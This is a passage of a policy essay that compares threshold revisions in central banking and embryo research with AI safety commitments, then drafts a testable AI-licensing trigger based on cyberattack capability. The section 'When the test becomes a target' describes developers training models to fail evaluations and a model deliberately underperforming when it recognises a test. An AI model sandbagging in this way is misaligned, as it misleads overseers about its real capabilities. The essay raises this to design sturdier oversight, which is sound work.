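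The bigger problem was that the banks mainly cared about slack in the economy, meaning how much more people could work and produce before inflation picked up. Unemployment can fall without any reduction in slack, because it counts only people who are looking for work.

Britain had about 2.5 million unemployed people in mid-2013. Unemployment would have fallen from 7.8 to 7 percent if roughly 260,000 of them had found jobs, or if about 280,000 had given up looking and nobody had found a job. The Bank of England had warned about the second possibility when it set the 7 percent threshold.

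Something similar happened in the United States in April 2014, when unemployment fell below 6.5 percent. According to the first official estimates, the labour force shrank by about 800,000 people that month, while the number in work hardly changed. Monthly figures are noisy, but a central bank that had promised to raise rates at 6.5 percent would have had to do so largely because people had stopped looking for jobs.

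Unemployment was a misleading measure in Britain for a different reason. The fall in unemployment was real, as almost half a million more people had found work in the six months after the Bank of England set its threshold. But the Bank still estimated spare capacity at 1 to 1.5 percent of output. Much of that came from employees who wanted to work longer hours, who aren't counted as unemployed.

About half of the slack was the gap between actual unemployment and the rate at which the Bank thought unemployment could settle in the medium term without pushing up inflation. Bank staff had put that rate at around 6.5 percent in August 2013. By February 2014, they had lowered their estimate to between 6 and 6.5 percent, which made 7 percent unemployment look further from the level at which inflation would become a problem.

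The Bank said it adjusted the estimate because long-term unemployment had fallen especially quickly. A sceptic could have accused it of doing so to avoid raising rates, but later events mostly supported its judgement. Inflation was close to zero in 2015, partly because oil had become cheaper, and unemployment fell to about 4 percent by 2018.

The new guidance was closer to what the Bank cared about, but it was harder for outsiders to check because it relied on the Bank's own estimate of spare capacity rather than the unemployment rate, which anyone can look up.

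### The 14-day limit on growing embryos

In 1984, a British government committee chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock recommended that nobody keep a human embryo alive in a laboratory for more than 14 days after fertilisation. Around day 14, a band of cells called the primitive streak appears, the first sign of where the body will form. An embryo normally can't split into identical twins after this, so some people regard the streak as the beginning of an individual.

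Parliament put the limit into law in 1990. Researchers may not keep an embryo after the primitive streak appears, and the law treats the streak as having appeared by the end of 14 days. Many other countries adopted the same limit in laws or guidelines. The limit restricted little research at first, because laboratories could usually keep an embryo alive for only about a week.

This changed in May 2016, when teams led by Ali Brivanlou at Rockefeller University and Magdalena Zernicka-Goetz at the University of Cambridge reported growing human embryos for 12 to 13 days. They used dishes and nutrients that let the embryos attach to a surface, roughly as they would in the womb. The embryos began to organise themselves into different tissues without contact with a mother's cells. Both teams ended their experiments to stay within the limit.

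Nobody knew how much longer the embryos would have survived. But in 2019, two teams in China grew monkey embryos to day 20, which suggested that human embryos could be grown past day 14.

The International Society for Stem Cell Research publishes guidelines that many universities, funders and journals follow. Its 2016 edition, released the same month as the experiments, still prohibited growing human embryos beyond 14 days. In May 2021, the society lifted that prohibition without setting a new limit. It called for public discussion in each country and said specialist reviewers could consider individual projects where the research was legal and had broad public support. Robin Lovell-Badge, who led the revision, said the change wasn't a green light for this research.

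Britain has since moved closer to changing its legal limit, which only Parliament can do. Its fertility regulator recommended a 28-day limit in 2024, and Sciencewise's *14-day Rule for Human Embryo Research* (2025) reports on a UK-wide public dialogue on the question. In December 2026, the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent ethics body that took part in the dialogue, found a strong case for a maximum of 30 days under strict conditions. The council wants to allow this case by case, where scientifically justified, according to Gènéthique's *Royaume-Uni : le Nuffield Council on Bioethics favorable à la recherche* (2026).

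### Goalpost-moving or proper review

The timing is the most obvious reason for suspicion. Researchers accepted the limit for three decades while they couldn't reach it, and calls to revisit it appeared within days of the first experiments that came close. Nothing about the primitive streak had changed, so if its appearance was a good reason to stop in 1990, it was still a good reason in 2021.

The limit also helped win public acceptance for embryo research. People who tolerated the research because it would stop at 14 days could reasonably feel cheated if it continued past that point. Warnock argued in 2017 that only a fixed limit can prevent a slippery slope. The scientific case for studying embryos on day 20 could later become a case for studying them on day 40.

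The bioethicists Insoo Hyun, Amy Wilkerson and Josephine Johnston argued in 2016 that the 14-day limit was a compromise that allowed research while respecting people who objected to it, and was never meant to mark the exact moment when an embryo gains moral status. A compromise depends on what each side gives up. Researchers gave up almost nothing by stopping at day 14 in 1984, but they now give up a chance to study a period when organs begin to form and some pregnancies fail.

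Researchers have very little human tissue from the third and fourth weeks of development, but from about day 28 they can study tissue donated after terminations. The proposed limits of 28 and 30 days are therefore less arbitrary than simply doubling the old one, though they wouldn't satisfy someone who objects to any research after the primitive streak appears.

Britain's process looks more like proper review than the society's. By the tests for honest revision that apply to AI companies, the strongest evidence for Britain is that it has kept the 14-day limit in force through ten years of argument. The society called for public discussion but lifted its own prohibition before most of that discussion had happened. It could have kept the limit as a default and made an exception for any country whose public had agreed to a longer one.

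### What the two cases have in common

In both fields, people reconsidered the threshold when they were close to reaching it. The Federal Reserve revised its guidance at 7.0 percent and again at 6.7, the Bank of England did so at 7.1, and the debate about embryos revived at day 13. Some of these revisions were well justified, so revising a threshold when it is close doesn't by itself show bad faith. Anyone who publishes a threshold can expect to face the question of whether to revise it at that point and could prepare earlier, which the banks and the embryo researchers mostly didn't do.

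In both fields, people also kept to the old threshold while they argued about what should replace it. Neither bank raised rates before unemployment reached its threshold, and no laboratory had publicly reported growing a human embryo past 14 days when the society changed its guidelines.

The Bank of England explained in 2013 that it was using unemployment as a proxy for slack in the economy, and described how that measure might mislead. British law on embryo research mentions the primitive streak as well as the 14 days. Because what each number stood for was on record, critics could judge whether each proposed change still served the original purpose.

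### Where the comparison with AI fails

Thresholds in both fields were much easier to measure than AI capabilities are. Government statisticians calculate unemployment by a published method, and central banks don't control the result. Anyone with a record of when fertilisation took place can check whether an embryo has reached the 14-day limit. By contrast, AI developers usually test their own models, and the scores depend on how hard they try to draw out what a model can do.

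A laboratory also knows when an embryo is approaching the 14-day limit, so it can stop in time. An AI developer may find out that a model has crossed a threshold only after training it, when staff are already using the model.

New techniques can make even an easily measured threshold hard to apply. In 2023, researchers reported using stem cells to build structures that resemble human embryos at about 14 days. These embryo models involve no fertilisation, so they have no obvious day zero, and Britain's 14-day limit doesn't clearly apply to them. Compute thresholds for AI go out of date in a similar way.

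Mistakes are also easier to correct in central banking than in AI development. A central bank that raises rates too late can raise them faster afterwards, though the delay usually leads to a period of higher inflation. A developer can't take back a dangerous model's weights after publishing them.

The most important difference between these cases and AI is competition. The Federal Reserve had no rival to lose business to while it waited for unemployment to reach 6.5 percent. Embryo researchers do compete, but the British law applies to every laboratory in the country, and a team that stopped at day 13 mainly risked losing a discovery to a team abroad. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause because it feared that less careful rivals would carry on, and a long pause could cost a leading AI company billions of dollars. The banks and embryo researchers had fairly little to lose by keeping to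 their thresholds, so their restraint is weak evidence that AI companies will keep to theirs when much more is at stake.

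## How to write a position that can be checked

Careful drafting can't make authors keep their promises, but it can let outsiders see when they haven't. Take an invented ministry that opposes licensing AI models because they can't yet carry out long cyberattacks alone. It is writing in January 2026, three months before Mythos Preview's results on the TLO exercise, so the belief is reasonable. Its first draft reads:

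> The ministry sees no case for licensing AI models at present. It will keep developments under close review and may consider further measures if capabilities advance significantly.

No test result could contradict this draft. Companies write this way too. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that most use phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate", even for decisions as large as pausing development.

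The ministry can repair the draft in six steps, taken in this order.

| Step | Weak sentence | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| 1. State the position and its assumption | "The ministry sees no case for licensing at present." | "The ministry opposes licensing because no model can yet carry out a long cyberattack alone." |
| 2. Name the observation that would defeat the assumption | "We will think again if AI becomes capable of serious cyberattacks." | "We will change our position if a model can take over a company network without human help in at least half of its attempts." |
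| 3. Fix the test and the burden of proof | "We will consider all relevant evidence." | "Each model attempts 40 unpublished networks, and 14 successes meet the condition." |
| 4. Name a judge who doesn't gain from the answer | "The ministry will decide, in consultation with industry." | "A university laboratory chosen by parliament runs the test and publishes the score." |
| 5. State the response and its deadline | "The ministry will develop suitable measures." | "The ministry will introduce a licensing bill within 90 days." |
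| 6. Limit amendment | "The ministry may update this position from time to time." | "Changes need 90 days' public notice and don't apply to a test that has already begun." |

### Reason, observation and test

In the first step, the ministry chooses which reason its position depends on. It might oppose licensing because models are harmless, because licences would burden small companies, or because criminal law already covers hacking, and each reason would need a different condition. If the minister says models are harmless but would still oppose licensing after one had taken over a hundred networks, he should publish his real objection.

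A 50 percent success rate is a high threshold for this danger, because an attacker can try again. If an attempt costs $100 in computing, a model that succeeds one time in ten gives a criminal access to a company network for about $1,000. The burden of proof partly makes up for the high threshold, because the ministry treats unsettled scores as meeting the condition. In the earlier 40-task example, scores from 14 to 26 were unsettled, so in practice the ministry acts at 35 percent. This is reasonable because its response is only a bill, which parliament can reject. If the response were to shut down a model that millions of people use, the ministry would have a better case for waiting for a score of 27.

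Somebody also has to pay for the test. Forty realistic networks would be expensive to build, and if the ministry doesn't set aside the money, the test won't be run and the ministry will never have to act.

### Judge, response and amendment

If the ministry judges whether its own condition has been met, a finding that it has would force the ministry to announce that its policy is out of date. If developers judge it, they would be deciding whether they need a licence. The national cybersecurity agency has the right skills, but it would probably run the licensing scheme and gain staff from it. A laboratory that earns the same fee whatever it finds has less at stake, provided the ministry can't cancel its contract.

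The laboratory needs the developers' models, but the ministry has no power to demand them. The ministry can instead count a refusal to share a model as meeting the condition, since nobody can rule out a capability in a model they haven't tested. Most developers would then have a reason to cooperate. A developer that wanted licensing could refuse in order to meet the condition, but a licensing bill would still need parliament's approval.

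The ministry promises only to introduce a bill, because it can't control whether the bill passes. Once the threshold is met, the ministry must introduce the bill, and merely reconsidering its position would break the promise.

The amendment rule has to cover tests that have already begun. Otherwise the ministry could announce a change on the day of an unwelcome result, and the new text would take effect just as the bill was due. The notice should include a marked-up copy and the reasons for the change, so that readers can check it for any of the five moves companies have used to rewrite their conditions.

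### The full version and three results

> The ministry opposes licensing AI models because none can yet carry out a long cyberattack alone. It will change its position if a model can take over a company network without human help in at least half of its attempts. A university laboratory chosen by parliament will test each developer's strongest model within 30 days of release, with safeguards off, on 40 unpublished networks that each take skilled attackers at least 20 hours. Staff may restart a stalled run but not give advice. The laboratory will publish the score. A score of 14 or more meets the condition, and so does a developer's refusal to supply its model. The ministry will introduce a licensing bill within 90 days after the condition is met. It will change this text only after 90 days' public notice, with reasons and a marked-up copy, and no change will apply to a test that has already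 begun. The text expires on January 31, 2027, unless the ministry renews it after a public review.

If the laboratory reports on March 2 that a model took control of 31 of the 40 networks, the condition is met and the bill is due by May 31. On June 1, anyone can check whether the ministry kept its promise.

If the model takes over 4 networks, the condition is clearly unmet. The ministry can keep opposing licensing and now has evidence for its view, but only until the next model is released. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time to break into the AI Security Institute's hardest network, while GPT-6 Astra, released eight weeks later, broke in on every run it completed.

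The ambiguous result is 17 successes, 5 of which came after staff restarted a stalled run. Under the first draft, the ministry could call this a failure because 17 is less than half of 40, and its critics could call it an alarming success. Under the full version, restarts are allowed and 17 is more than 14, so the ministry must introduce the bill. If the text had banned restarts, the score would have been 12 and the ministry would not have had to act.

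Some ambiguity would remain. Suppose the laboratory later finds that a fault in its own set-up helped the model in 4 of the 17 successes. That leaves 13, one fewer than the condition requires, and the text has no rule for faulty tests. A technical annex could require the laboratory to repeat those attempts on repaired networks. The annex should also list the developers and describe the networks, because people could disagree about what "strongest model" and "skilled attackers" mean.

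The ministry would probably have had to act before the end of 2026. The institute tested the Astra models on one network with no active defenders, so its results don't give a score out of 40. Still, a score of 13 or lower for either model would be surprising.

### How early to start preparing

Ninety days is enough time to finish a bill but not to set up a licensing office. If the safeguards that licences would require, and the inspectors to check them, take six months to put in place, the ministry has to start before any model meets its condition.

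The network test may give little warning, as the jump from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra suggests. A general capability index usually moves more gradually, so the ministry could use one to decide when to begin:

Early-warning margin = points gained per year × years of preparation

Epoch AI found that the best score on its index had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, a ministry that needs six months to prepare must start when the best score is 7 points below the level at which it expects the dangerous capability.

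Progress was faster in the autumn of 2026. According to Epoch AI's November figures, the record rose from 169 for GPT-6 Astra, released on September 3, to 174 for Anthropic's Fable 5.2, released on November 9. Five points in about ten weeks is 26 or 27 points a year, so the margin becomes 13 to 14 points. If the ministry checks the index once every three months, it might start three months late and would need a margin of about 20 points.

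Two models are a weak basis for a trend. Epoch AI's 90 percent range for a recent model is roughly 3 points either way, so if the errors are independent, the true rise that autumn could have been anywhere from about 1 point to 9. But it is better for the licensing office to open early because the margin was too wide than for the dangerous model to arrive first because the margin was too narrow. The ministry should therefore use the faster of the long-term and recent paces.

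The position also has to compare scores from the same edition of the index. In September, Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, written for Epoch AI, gave Astra a score of 166, not 169. According to Globaia, which charts the data, Epoch AI recalculates the whole index when it adds models and benchmarks, which can move older scores by a few points. That is probably why the two scores differ. Someone who subtracted September's 166 from November's 174 would find a rise of 8 points and set a margin of 21 or 22.

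Small differences matter even with the basic 7-point margin. If the ministry had correctly guessed that models would be able to break into the institute's hardest network at a score of 166, it would have started preparing at 159. On Epoch AI's figures, GPT-5.5 Pro was the first model to pass that level, on April 23, 133 days before Astra's release. If the starting level had been one point lower, GPT-5.4 Pro would have passed it on March 5, and the ministry would have had its six months. With a 13-point margin, preparation would have begun in November 2025.

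### Slack for forecasts that are too slow

All these margins assume that progress continues at a known pace, but recent forecasts have mostly been too slow. Todd (2026) scored 18 months of forecasts that October in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. The general public and superforecasters (people with the best records at predicting world events) underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it by less, and the leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it.

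Todd included his own mistakes. He had expected faster progress than most people did, and predicted that AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and 97 percent in 2030. AI scored 40 percent by the end of 2025 and 94 percent by September 2026. Some experts were much further off. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate was that AI would solve a major open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one of the prize problems in September 2026.

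The errors didn't all go one way. Most forecasters correctly expected little effect on employment or economic output by now, and Todd thinks his own forecast for AI companies' revenue may prove too high. Forecasts for 2025 were also fairly good overall. Epoch AI found that the median forecast for FrontierMath that year was 40 percent and the result was 40.7. The largest miss was on Cybench, a test of hacking ability, where forecasters expected 62 percent and AI scored 82. One benchmark isn't much evidence, but the ministry's condition is about hacking, so underestimating AI's hacking ability is the kind of error it most needs to avoid.

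Todd says his forecasts were too slow because he hedged between an older, slower trend and the newer, faster one, and because he misread low scores. On the curve that benchmark scores tend to follow, a rise from 2 to 4 percent is as big a step as a rise from 10 to 20, though it looks tiny. The ministry could make the same mistake with its own test. If one model takes over 1 network out of 40 and the next takes over 2, the condition looks far away, but three more doublings would bring the score to 16.

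A simple way to allow for this is to plan for twice the pace that the long-term trend implies. That would give the ministry a margin of 14 points, about what the autumn's pace required. Doubling the pace wouldn't have been enough for the researchers who expected to wait until 2054.

### When the test becomes a target

Once licensing depends on a score, a developer that wants to avoid it has a reason to seek a low score. It could train its model to fail at this kind of task, or submit a weaker version than the one it sells. Using several indicators makes this harder. Alongside the score, the ministry could use a count of serious new flaws the model finds in widely used software and a report from professional attackers who have tried it, and act if any two of the three indicate danger.

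Suppose a position names three indicators, each with a 20 percent chance of missing a real capability and a 10 percent chance of a false alarm, and the errors are independent. A rule that requires two of the three would miss the capability about 10 percent of the time and raise a false alarm about 3 percent of the time. Acting on any one of them would cut the misses to less than 1 percent but raise false alarms to 27 percent.

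Published indices disagree enough that relying on a single one is risky. Epoch AI ranked GPT-6 Astra first in September, but Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gave it the same score as GPT-5.6 Sol on its general index, 5 points behind Fable 5.1. A high general score also doesn't guarantee success at a particular job. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's work. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch AI's index, met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

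Extra indicators help much less if they fail together. A model that recognises when it is being tested could deliberately underperform on all three. Indicators also become less useful as models approach the maximum score. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports scores of 98 percent or more on three difficult benchmarks, so someone has to keep writing new tests, and each replacement is another chance to change the threshold.

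### Dangers that nobody listed

The ministry's text covers only cyberattacks. If a model helped someone make a biological weapon, the ministry could go on opposing licensing without breaking its word. Companies have the same gap, and most of them scored close to zero in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* for commitments to look for unknown risks. The ministry could add a catch-all clause:

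> If an AI system causes serious harm of a kind this text doesn't cover, or the laboratory warns that one soon could, the ministry will publish within 30 days whether it still opposes licensing, and why.

The clause requires an explanation rather than a bill, because nobody can choose the right response to an unknown danger in advance. The Hugging Face incident would probably have triggered the clause, and the ministry would have had to explain by August why the incident didn't change its view.

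A ministry that didn't want to change its view could reply in one dismissive paragraph. The clause also can't help when the first sign of a danger is the catastrophe itself.

### When competition makes a promise too expensive

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines a similar problem between countries, which is how the United States could convince its rivals that it wouldn't use powerful AI to threaten their survival. One method is for the United States to make breaking its promise harmful to itself, for example through a public pledge that would damage its reputation if broken. The paper describes two ways this can fail. The gain from breaking the promise may come to exceed the harm, or the people in charge may change, or want different things once they have more power.

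AI companies already face the first problem. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million each time it violates its own safety framework. Todd puts Anthropic's annualized revenue in September 2026 at about $65 billion, so the maximum fine for one violation would equal about eight minutes of revenue. A fine set as a share of revenue, and repeated for each week of the violation, would keep up better with the temptation to violate the framework.

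The penalty could be a short law, passed in advance, that makes licences compulsory on day 91 if the ministry hasn't introduced its bill. This would be more useful than fining the ministry, which would only move public money around. Patell and Guest use the term "foreclosure guarantee" for a step like this, which makes a promise difficult or impossible to break later. The 90-day notice period also helps because it gives opponents time to organise and prevents a minister from dropping the condition in the week before a popular model comes out.

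Neither device can bind a later parliament, which could repeal the law and might well want to if other countries were advancing faster without licences. A three-month notice period only delays a government that is willing to wait.

### Triggers their authors never expect to meet

A ministry could promise to support licensing once a model had shut down a national power grid in 40 out of 40 attempts. This condition would be precise and measurable but almost worthless, because the ministry could use it to look open-minded without risking having to change its position.

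A dated review makes this harder to hide, especially if the author has to publish odds. At each review, the ministry would estimate the probability that a model will meet the condition before the next one. If its estimate is 2 percent, it should lower the threshold or admit that its opposition is close to unconditional. Outsiders could compare the estimate with those of independent forecasters, keeping in mind that forecasters have tended to expect AI progress later than it came. Over several reviews, outsiders could also see whether the ministry's low estimates were honest mistakes or a habit.

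The ministry's opposition to licensing expires on January 31, 2027 unless the ministry renews it. It could renew the position every year with the same remote trigger, but it would have to defend that decision in public alongside the latest test scores.
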